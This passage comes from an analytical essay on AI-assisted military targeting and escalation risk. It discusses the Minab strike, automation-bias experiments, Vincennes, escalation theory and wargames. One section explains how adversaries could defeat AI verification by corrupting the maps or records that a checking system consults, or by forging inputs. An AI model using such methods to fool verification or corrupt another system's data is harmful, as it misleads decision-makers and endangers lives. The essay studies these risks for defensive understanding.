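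Extra layers of review add less protection when every reviewer relies on the same text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three officers read a report before an operation and each has a 60% chance of noticing a given error. If they check it in different ways and their misses are unrelated, only 6.4% of errors get past all three. If they all read the same polished text and have nothing to compare it with, the second and third officers will mostly miss what the first missed, and close to 40% of errors may get through.

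People caught the error, and no adversary is known to have been involved. The incident shows that an AI mistake can put aircraft in the air, but it doesn't show how often review works, because mistakes that a supervisor catches in the first hour rarely make the news and those that nobody catches may never come to light.

### The school in Minab

In another case from the same war, nobody caught the error in time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. A United Nations mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children among the dead. An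 initial US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, but Foreign Policy In Focus notes that the Pentagon has not released a final conclusion.

The building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door. Defense One (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, one analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Planners used satellite imagery that was seven years old.

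A reviewer who looked only at the official record would have found nothing wrong with it. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, public information showed a school, and newer satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare old pictures with new ones had little reason to doubt the target. The military can test the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

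Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike on the Iranian school. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the conflict. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Semafor's sources blame people, not the software. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review that lists overreliance on AI alongside old imagery and staffing cuts.

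Most of these accounts are compatible. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures and did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. The database was wrong years before any language model processed it. It is still unclear whether the software led people to check less.

Defense One argues that Maven lets planners move from a suggested target to a selected one faster than anyone can validate the steps between. A rough workload calculation gives this some support. If 50 analysts each worked a 12-hour shift on 1,000 targets, each target would get 36 minutes of one analyst's time, which is probably enough to read a file but tight for comparing ten years of satellite pictures. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If the data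 were wrong for only 1% of those, about 135 strikes would have relied on false information.

But lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The missiles hit the school about an hour after the bombing began, so planners had presumably chosen the target beforehand, and the analyst's note had been available for nearly seven years. More time for review would not have helped people who couldn't access that note and hadn't been told to look for new pictures.

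The later changes address this more directly. US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Such software could well have identified the school, since it can compare thousands of old and new images without fatigue. It is less clear whether it would find errors that are less visible than a new wall.

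### A crew that misread correct data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's radar and computers had worked properly. Their recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code.

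The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. One operator reported a military identification code. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up another aircraft there. Others called out that the plane was descending when their own consoles showed it climbing. The large displays in front of the captain, Will Rogers, didn't show altitude, so he depended on what his crew told him. He decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing of the possible threat.

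Fogarty's report suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew already had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and of possible Iranian action around the Fourth of July weekend. Once someone had said "F-14", people fitted later readings to that label.

The frigate USS Sides was nearby and tracking the same aircraft, and its captain, David Carlson, had judged it no threat. He later wrote that he had wondered aloud in disbelief but had not thought to press Vincennes to identify the plane again.

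The case shows that human review can introduce errors. Unlike Stanislav Petrov, who was right to distrust his screen in 1983, Rogers's crew had correct data on their display and overruled it without noticing. The case also suggests that an adversary who wants to cause a false alarm may not need to corrupt the radar. Giving a tired crew a strong expectation beforehand, perhaps through a false intelligence warning, might be enough to make them misread a correct display.

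### Experiments on automation bias

Incidents don't show how common such mistakes are. Experiments can measure that, though usually with people who have no military training.

The largest experiment on a military task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

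People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overrate their ability. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser sounded also affected how much people relied on the advice. In a military that gives chatbots to everyone at once, a short training course might move many people from mild distrust to overconfidence.

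The advice in that experiment was a recommendation without reasons. Chatbots also give fluent reasons, and two studies from early 2026 deal with them. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) discusses both studies as warnings for the armed forces.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". In one experiment they added time pressure, and in another they paid people for correct answers and gave immediate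 feedback. Both changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty assistant still lowered accuracy.

The experiment suggests that people accept a wrong answer from the AI because they don't stop to test it. It is weaker evidence for Washington Technology's description of users as relying on the AI even when they know it is wrong.

The second study, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, examined chatbots that agree too readily. Its 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers by making guesses and receiving examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted what the person already believed. Participants who used it became more confident without getting closer to the rule, to about the same degree as those whose chatbot had been told to be agreeable. Participants whose examples were drawn at random from all those that satisfied the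 rule discovered it five times as often.

An analyst who already suspects that a ship is carrying nuclear parts could make the same mistake when asking a chatbot about its manifest. However, nobody has reported what the analyst in the Chinese ship case suspected beforehand.

None of the three experiments tested officers or intelligence analysts. Professionals have training, colleagues and a career to lose, which should make them more careful. They also work long shifts, read hundreds of routine reports that turn out to be correct, and answer to commanders who want results quickly, all of which could make them less careful. The effect may therefore be considerably larger or smaller in a headquarters, but the general result, that people check fluent machine answers less than they should, seems likely to carry over.

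Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that marked suspected Hamas members as targets, even though it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. +972's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputes this account and says its analysts must examine each target independently.

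### Trust that changes over time

Horowitz has since turned these findings into a wider account of how militaries come to trust a technology. He expects overconfidence early on and "trust gaps" later. In both cases, users misjudge how well the system works. The goal is calibration, meaning that users' expectations match the system's performance.

The harm from overconfidence depends on the task. Horowitz contrasts a calculator that splits a restaurant bill, where overconfidence does almost no harm, with a program that identifies missile launches, where it could be disastrous.

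Suppose that acting on a false report does 50 units of harm, and that a check catches 80% of false reports but does 1 unit of harm through lost time. If p is the chance that a report is false, checking prevents 0.8 × 50 × p units of harm on average, which exceeds the harm from lost time when p is above 2.5%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time but an officer thinks it is wrong only 1% of the time, the officer will skip a check that was worth making.

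If there is no time to check, acting on the report is better when 20(1 − p) exceeds 50p, or when p is below about 29%. An officer who knows that the error rate is 5% will act. One who lost faith after a scandal and estimates the rate at 40% will ignore the report, which will usually be true. The distrustful officer does the most harm when there is no time to check, while the overconfident officer does the most harm when there is time.

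Horowitz's sequence is plausible, but his experiment with Kahn doesn't directly confirm it. The experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge at one point in time, and the least experienced were mildly distrustful. His later account describes how confidence in a technology changes over time, starting with overconfidence. The two are consistent if most users of military AI in 2026 know a little about it, which seems true of people who use chatbots daily without knowing how they work.

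Overconfidence and distrust can also exist in the same organisation. Tucker reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that adversaries' simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. In the spring, an analyst in the same command had trusted a chatbot too much. Commanders may therefore doubt a genuine video from the field while accepting a summary from their own software.

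Calibration also requires feedback, and militaries are often slow to provide it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July 2026 that members of Congress were still asking for the results of the Minab investigation. EconoTimes reported in late October that the inquiry remained unpublished. The analysts who use Maven may have learned more from internal briefings, but allied forces and other agencies with similar software can't adjust their trust to an error rate they haven't been told.

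### Whether danger makes militaries careful

Horowitz raises the more hopeful possibility that the well-known risks of AI will make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms and where they keep people. He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where he admits there isn't enough evidence yet to judge AI's effect.

Some senior officers do show this caution, including Bradley in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (May 2026). Central Command also changed its procedures after Minab, as a careful organisation would, but it took a disaster to prompt the change, and part of the remedy was more AI.

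In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up military AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to The Jerusalem Post, the strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Schuler says that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

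The case of the Chinese ship suggests why caution about nuclear weapons may not extend to routine uses of AI. Governments surround launch decisions with rules because the danger is obvious, but looking up a cargo manifest seems like clerical work. The analyst probably didn't realise the query could lead to a clash between two nuclear powers, and nobody reviewing office software would have classed it as high-risk. Horowitz's argument is therefore probably right about the most obviously dangerous uses of AI but weaker for ordinary ones, whose results can become dangerous as they pass up the chain of command.

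### Why a designed error is harder to catch

Reviewers catch an error when it conflicts with other information they can check in the time they have. In three or four minutes, a ship's crew can reread its own consoles and ask one other ship. In an hour or two, a headquarters can telephone the analyst and read the intelligence behind a report. Ordering new satellite images and comparing them with old ones may take a day or more. Extra time helps only if there is a second source and someone has the job of checking it, as Minab showed.

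An accidental error usually conflicts with other evidence, because nobody has altered that evidence to match it. CNN's account suggests that such a conflict saved the Chinese ship. Officials checked the intelligence behind the finished report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, presumably because the original intelligence didn't support its conclusion. If an adversary had forged the manifest instead, the chatbot would have read it correctly, and officials who checked the original would have found the nuclear components listed there.

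The improvements after Minab have a similar limit. The Decoder mentions checking targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, which would probably have identified the school. But outsiders can suggest changes to many public maps. An adversary that knew about the check could label a command post as a school to protect it, or try to remove a real school from the map in the hope that an American missile would hit it. Software that rechecks its own intelligence will also reach the same answer if someone has corrupted all the records it consults.

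An adversary can also choose when to introduce errors. In the example above, officers who have learned that 5% of reports are false are right to act on them when there is no time to check. If an adversary waits for a crisis and raises that figure to 30%, acting becomes the wrong choice, but officers who rely on their experience will still act. Good calibration in peacetime doesn't protect them, because it is based on accidental errors rather than deliberate ones.

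Deception is difficult too, though. The forger of a manifest would need to know that an American analyst would read it, and would have to make it match the port's records, the crew's messages and the ship's route. One phone call to an ally in the loading port might expose the forgery. Forgers also can't test their work on the real reviewers, so they may get a format or a date wrong. A crude forgery could be easier to catch than an honest mistake, since reviewers who find one false detail will look for others.

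If checks miss one in ten accidental errors but half of the well-designed deliberate ones, the invented odds at the start of this account rise from one escalation per 1,000 false signals to five when the errors are deliberate. The true figures could be better or worse. In every well-documented case so far of military AI producing or passing on a dangerous error, the error was accidental, so there is almost no evidence of how well reviewers catch deliberate deception.

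## How a mistaken act becomes escalation between states

A commander who fires a missile on false information does not necessarily start a war. The missile may fall into the sea, and if it hits a ship, the government that owns the ship can protest, demand compensation or accept an apology. Arif's argument holds only if that government responds with more force, and whether it does depends largely on what it thinks happened and why.

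### Whose intention is missing

Arif's phrase "escalation not by intent" covers several situations. Suppose a false radar track leads a coastal battery to launch a missile that sinks a neighbour's patrol ship. If software launched the missile and nobody with authority had ordered it, this is accidental escalation. If the commander ordered the launch, thinking the target was a drone that nobody would fight over, it is inadvertent escalation. If a third country planted the track to make the two neighbours fight, it is catalytic escalation, regardless of who or what launched the missile.

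But the government might also see the track, conclude that an invasion has begun and order strikes on the neighbour's ports. That escalation would be deliberate, and the only mistake would be about the facts. The same is true of a government that attacks because false data make victory look easy. Tighter control over who can launch a missile helps prevent accidental escalation, but not a deliberate war based on a false belief.

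Whoever plants the false information may not want escalation either. An electronic warfare unit might plant false tracks to hide a real reconnaissance flight, and a weak state might plant phantom missile launchers to look stronger. Both hope the other side will hold its fire, so a clash would surprise them too. Escalation is the goal only when a third party wants a war between others.

### When both sides fear a surprise attack

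In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply between two rational players. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.40, so both hold back. Knowing that the other side is worried does not change this. Once either side's chance passes 50%, both attack at once. A known risk therefore either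 justifies an attack by itself or has no effect on the decision.

The result changes if each side can adjust its warning system when it fears an attack. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely lowers its warning threshold, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices and lowers its own threshold. Schelling found that this process may stabilise or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

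A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much each side's reaction to the other matters. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 10%. If an adversary then corrupts one side's data and raises that side's starting 1% to 2%, the sum of the two chances rises by 2 percentage points when each side adds half of the other's chance, and by 10 when each adds nine-tenths.

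Something like the start of such a spiral happened during the Yom Kippur War of 1973. The United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear warheads to Egypt, according to *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020). That belief helped set off an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviet Union to begin its own. Neither side went further. Nobody is known to have planted the error, so the episode is evidence about how a rival reacts to a mistake, not about deception.

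The two sides may find it hard to calm down even after someone exposes the error. A false track that lasted ten minutes could leave two navies on alert for days. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, points out that when both sides are on extraordinary alert, the one that relaxes first may leave itself open to attack. High alert may also produce more false alarms, which each side is readier to take seriously.

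All of this depends on an advantage in striking first. Schelling calls this advantage the crucial premise of the idea of accidental war, because a state that loses nothing by waiting an hour can wait for better evidence.

### Interference with systems that nuclear forces also use

An attempt to blind a conventional force can look like the start of a much larger attack. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) argues that ordinary land, sea and air operations could naturally create pressure to use nuclear weapons, without a mindless accident or anyone preferring nuclear war. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) focuses on the satellites, radars and radio links that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these systems, even those in space or far from the fighting.

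Suppose a state wants to stop its rival's coastal missiles from receiving target data, so it interferes with a communications satellite that the rival's nuclear forces also use. The rival can't reach some of its nuclear units and doesn't know why. It has to consider that someone is cutting its communications before a nuclear strike, so it disperses its nuclear missiles. The first state sees them leave their garrisons and has to decide what that means.

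Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls strikes of this kind "incidental attacks", because the damage to nuclear command is a side effect of a conventional aim. He thinks the risk is growing, partly because the United States now relies more on dual-use systems and has fewer spares, having cut costs after the Cold War. New weapons could also turn more systems into targets. Early-warning satellites, for example, are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range gliding missiles. If the United States deploys such missiles with conventional warheads, Russia's warning satellites will become useful in a conventional war, which will give Washington a reason to attack them.

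Spoofing and data corruption are harder to recognise as attacks than a missile strike is. A satellite that has exploded was probably attacked, but one that is sending bad data may just be faulty. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military systems with AI are becoming so complex that operators will struggle to tell foreign interference from a breakdown. They could overlook real sabotage or mistake a software bug for an attack.

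Spying can cause the same confusion, and Acton warns about cyber espionage in particular. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why machine learning could lead to more of it. No known defence protects a model against every kind of deception, so a defender may need to break into its rival's network to learn which kind to prepare for. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it may see it as an even greater threat than ordinary hacking, whatever the intruder's motive, because the intruder might have learned how to defeat the rival's own defences.

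Nuclear doctrine could make a mistaken act more dangerous. Acton notes that China appears to be considering whether to launch its missiles while an attack is still under way. If it does adopt that policy, the loss of a warning radar in a conventional war could make leaders in Beijing fear that they must use their nuclear forces or lose them. In 2018, the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster. He doesn't believe the United States could destroy all of China's or Russia's nuclear weapons, but in a preface published by the Carnegie Endowment, he argues that American leaders might be reluctant to give up the option of trying, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work. If they thought they were about to lose the sensors needed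 for the attempt, they might act early.

No state is known to have used nuclear weapons after losing a command link, so this argument rests on incentives rather than past cases. A government is also less likely to assume the worst if it knows its rival may have a purely conventional reason for attacking a dual-use satellite, but it is doubtful that this awareness is widespread. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think politicians and military experts, including those in Russia, underestimate the danger because they firmly believe any escalation would be deliberate.

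Stronger denial forces might reduce this danger. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and plans to reinforce them quickly, so Acton expects that in a war the United States would strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time. A larger force stationed there would provoke Moscow in peacetime but would make those strikes less necessary.

### Blaming the wrong state

In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that someone was breaking into its computers from Abu Dhabi. The United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, and investigators at first blamed the Iraqis. Washington sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

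*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to illustrate misidentification, in which a defender detects an attack but blames the wrong party. The paper distinguishes misidentification from a false alarm and a missed attack. The Stuxnet computer worm is an example of a missed attack. It damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges for more than a year while Iranian officials blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.

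In their model, a defender faces several possible attackers and receives an unreliable signal about who, if anyone, has attacked. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty state and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only if it believes the probability that a suspect is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

The attackers affect each other even if they never interact. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less fear of punishment. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and needs that 75% confidence before it retaliates. It misses a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the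 ones it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer trust the signal that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating when it sees that signal. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity, which makes the signal that points to Israel unreliable too. Iran ends up retaliating against neither country, and both attack whenever they can.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, confusion about who attacked weakens deterrence mainly by causing too little retaliation. They add that a defender able to commit to a response in advance may do best to respond less aggressively after especially ambiguous attacks. This counts against the idea that a forged attack will easily provoke a war with the wrong state.

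However, the model stops after the defender retaliates, so it leaves out what a wrongly accused state does next, which is the step that matters for escalation. It also assumes that an impostor wants only to avoid punishment. Its result is still worrying in a crisis, because impostors do best by imitating a state that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Russian military intelligence did this when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics. Two navies facing each other across a strait are each other's obvious suspects, so a third party could easily frame either one.

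The defender may also require less proof in a crisis, because failing to respond seems worse. If y rises to 0.6, it will retaliate when it is just over 40% sure of the accused state's guilt, even though that state is then more likely innocent than guilty. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues warn that hitting back hard after every cyber attack risks punishing the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

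### Automated responses to automated errors

Software on both sides could take several escalatory steps before anyone had checked the first. For example, one navy's software might mistake a survey drone for an attack drone and switch on a fire-control radar, the kind that guides missiles. The other navy's software might correctly detect the radar, treat it as a sign of an imminent launch and start jamming. The first system might then classify the jamming as the opening of an attack and fire at the jammer. If each reaction took ten seconds, the whole exchange would take half a minute. After the first mistake, each program would have been responding to something the other side had actually done.

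Someone injecting false information would need to cause only the first mistake, and could leave no trace of the interference in the later exchanges. Investigators on each side would find records of a real hostile act by the other.

There is no well-documented case of two states' automated systems doing this. The closest thing to an automated nuclear response was the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz explains that, by most accounts, it would detect a nuclear attack, check for a response from the General Staff and, if none came, pass launch authority to local commanders.

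Horowitz worries that fear of a faster conventional war could lead nuclear-armed states to delegate launch authority in advance. Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on its escalation thresholds and then give commanders advance authority to act when time is short, to avoid both escalation and paralysis. The two views can be reconciled because Horowitz is writing about nuclear weapons and Kunertova about a wider range of responses, some much less dangerous to authorise in advance than others, as jamming a drone is compared with sinking a ship.

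Horowitz also thinks faster detection could give leaders more time to think. That helps less on a ship defending itself against missiles, where a crew with only seconds to react may have to choose between trusting the software and not responding.

### A false track in a strait

In an invented crisis, an island state and a larger mainland state are a week into a dispute over ship inspections. At 2.10 a.m. a mainland electronic warfare unit tries to hide a reconnaissance flight by sending false echoes to one of the island's coastal radars. The echoes look like six fast boats 20 kilometres from the beach, approaching at 40 knots and due to land in about 16 minutes.

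The radar's software could reject the echoes, perhaps because their strength doesn't vary as real boats' would, and the crisis would end there. If it accepts them, the duty officer checks a second radar at 2.12, finds its picture cluttered by rain, and decides that the boats are real. A clear night or a patrol aircraft overhead could stop the sequence here.

At 2.15 the battery commander disperses his launchers and asks headquarters for permission to fire. Headquarters could tell him to wait for a lookout with a thermal camera to check the report, but it gives permission. Two missiles fly to the reported position and find no boats. One continues and hits a mainland patrol ship farther out, killing eleven sailors.

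The mainland government learns that the island has fired on its ship for no apparent reason. It could telephone the island's government, or wait until morning. The electronic warfare unit knows about the false boats, but its work is secret and nobody in the capital connects them with the attack on the ship. At 3.05 the government orders a strike on the battery, and the island's other batteries return fire.

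Nobody wanted this escalation. The island's commander chose to fire but did not mean to fire at a patrol ship, so his part is inadvertent escalation. The mainland struck deliberately, acting on a false belief about the island's motive, and its own unit had caused the error.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to insert a false track has a 20% chance of succeeding undetected, the officer then has a 50% chance of believing it, the commander a 30% chance of acting on it, and the rival a 20% chance of answering with force. With these invented figures, one attempt would have a 0.6% chance of ending in an exchange of fire (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2). Fifty independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of causing at least one exchange (1 − 0.994⁵⁰).

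The probability that the rival responds with force is especially doubtful because it depends on what the missile hits. Kunertova describes a workshop at which experts discussed an imagined attack on the Baltic region by swarms of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes. They cared about the target, the physical damage and the casualties, but not about the use of AI. A missile that fell into empty water would probably have led to a protest, but the deaths of eleven sailors would make force much more likely.

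### Why the attempts are not independent

The 26% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice, attempts against the same radar will often succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the island's software has a flaw that lets in every false track, and an 80% chance that it has no flaw and lets in none. A single attempt still has a 0.6% chance of ending in an exchange of fire. Over fifty attempts, however, the chance is about 16%, because there is an 80% chance that all fifty fail at the first step.

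Crews also learn. If the island's officers expose some of the false tracks in the first ten attempts and afterwards believe only one in ten of those that get through, the chance over fifty attempts falls to about 10%. (They may then also disbelieve a real landing.)

Crises, by contrast, raise the four probabilities. Suppose they rise to 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A single attempt then has an 8.4% chance of ending in an exchange of fire. Five attempts have about a 36% chance of causing at least one exchange, which is higher than the chance from fifty attempts at the original odds.

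### Doubts that wars start by accident

Many scholars doubt that wars ever begin this way. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the leaders of July 1914 understood that mobilising meant war, and did not lose control to their armies' mobilisation timetables. Quackenbush (2023) notes that modern research suggests the First World War, the usual example of an accidental war, came from deliberate choices, yet theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea that wars can start by accident.

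States also tolerate many deadly incidents without going to war. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers without starting a war between the United States and Iran. The shootdowns of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and Iran Air Flight 655 killed more than 550 people in total and did not lead to war either.

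Pottinger and Turpin (2024) conclude that unless Taipei and Washington accept that accidents don't cause wars, fear of accidents may make them act so tentatively that they look weak and erode deterrence. *How America and China Could Stumble to War*, in The National Interest, argues instead that once forces are moving, misunderstandings and miscalculations can escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended.

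Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an accidental war. Schelling wrote in 1960 that "accidents do not cause war", but he added that they can trigger the decisions that do. A government that attacks after a false alarm has made a decision, and a historian could reasonably classify the war as deliberate. The lack of accidental wars is therefore good evidence that wars nobody chose are rare, but much weaker evidence that leaders rarely choose war because their information is wrong.

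The absorbed incidents are more directly relevant, since premise five concerns how a rival responds, but they are imperfect tests. In 1962 American leaders knew that they had lost an aircraft over Cuba and roughly why, whereas corrupted information might leave leaders unsure of even that much. But the same crisis suggests that restraint can protect a government from errors it hasn't discovered. Acton describes how the Soviet Union sent Cuba about eighty nuclear-armed coastal defence cruise missiles. American intelligence spotted the missiles but mistook them for conventional ones, and the US military planned an invasion on that basis. Because the United States held back, it never carried out the plans based on that mistake.

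Deterrence by denial also failed here. The nuclear missiles could have destroyed a landing force, but they did nothing to deter one because the Americans didn't know what they were.

A long run of absorbed incidents doesn't prove that the danger is negligible. If governments had absorbed 100 comparable incidents and none had led to war, the true chance of war could still be as high as about 3% per incident. Nor does absorbing an incident end the quarrel behind it. CNAS notes that Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 did not set off a full-scale conflict, but the two countries were at war by June 2025. (That war began with a deliberate Israeli attack, which fits the sceptics' account.)

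The sceptics have a strong case that one false track is unlikely to lead to a major war, but their case is weaker against the limited exchange of fire in the strait example. If the rival answered with force in only 3% of cases instead of 20%, the chance of at least one exchange of fire over fifty independent attempts would fall from 26% to about 4%. As for Pottinger and Turpin's worry, a defender can build its defences boldly and still require good evidence before firing.

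### What the injector risks

An injector's reason to hold back depends on what it wants. In the strait example, the mainland unit's deception gets in and is believed in 10% of attempts, and it leads to an exchange of fire in 0.6%. If a failed attempt does no harm to the mainland, the deception is worthwhile unless an exchange of fire would be more than about 17 times as bad as successful concealment is good. Most governments would consider it far worse than that, so a government that made this calculation would probably forbid the deception. But the officer who plans it may think only about protecting the flight and never consider what a frightened battery commander could do.

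If a state fakes extra launchers to look stronger, a rival that believes they are real may attack before it expects them to be ready. If the rival discovers the trick, it may dismiss the state's next genuine display of strength.

Schelling's model gives both kinds of injector a further reason for restraint, because corrupting an enemy's warning system makes the enemy more likely to attack the injector out of nervousness. He compares two hostile states to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise neither can do business. A state may likewise gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

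A third party that wants a war between other states has to fear discovery, but not that attack. Suppose it would gain as much from the war as it would lose from being discovered. If a single attempt has a 0.6% chance of success and a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. In a crisis, where the chance of success is 8.4%, the expected gain is larger. The attempt also becomes more attractive if investigators already suspect someone else.

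Some people who inject false information won't consider the risk of escalation. The teenagers who broke into the Pentagon's computers in 1998, for example, presumably didn't consider that the United States might attack Iraq because of the break-in.

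## What wargames and AI simulations show

There are too few real cases to know how often a commander acts on a false track, or how often a rival then answers with force. Wargames, in which people or AI models make the decisions in an invented crisis, can supply some numbers and let researchers run the same crisis again with one thing changed. Several recent experiments test parts of Arif's claim, but none tests all of it, and those with the most alarming results used AI models as the players.

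### Human teams with a weapon against nuclear command

The largest relevant wargame with human players involved 580 people in 115 teams (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*). Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state and wrote a plan for each of two scenarios. In the first, an equally strong neighbour had seized a border region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Nobody played the neighbour, so no team saw a response to its plan.

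The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The rest had both the weapon and the vulnerability, or neither. The descriptions of the weapon and the vulnerability used nearly the same words, and both left it uncertain how long the effect would last.

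| Briefing | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The percentages for the second are based on few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is roughly six teams and 11% roughly three, so the gap between those two groups could easily be chance. The gap between teams with and without the cyber weapon is less likely to be chance. If the weapon had no effect, the probability that all nine nuclear attacks would come from the half of the teams that had it is about 1 in 700.

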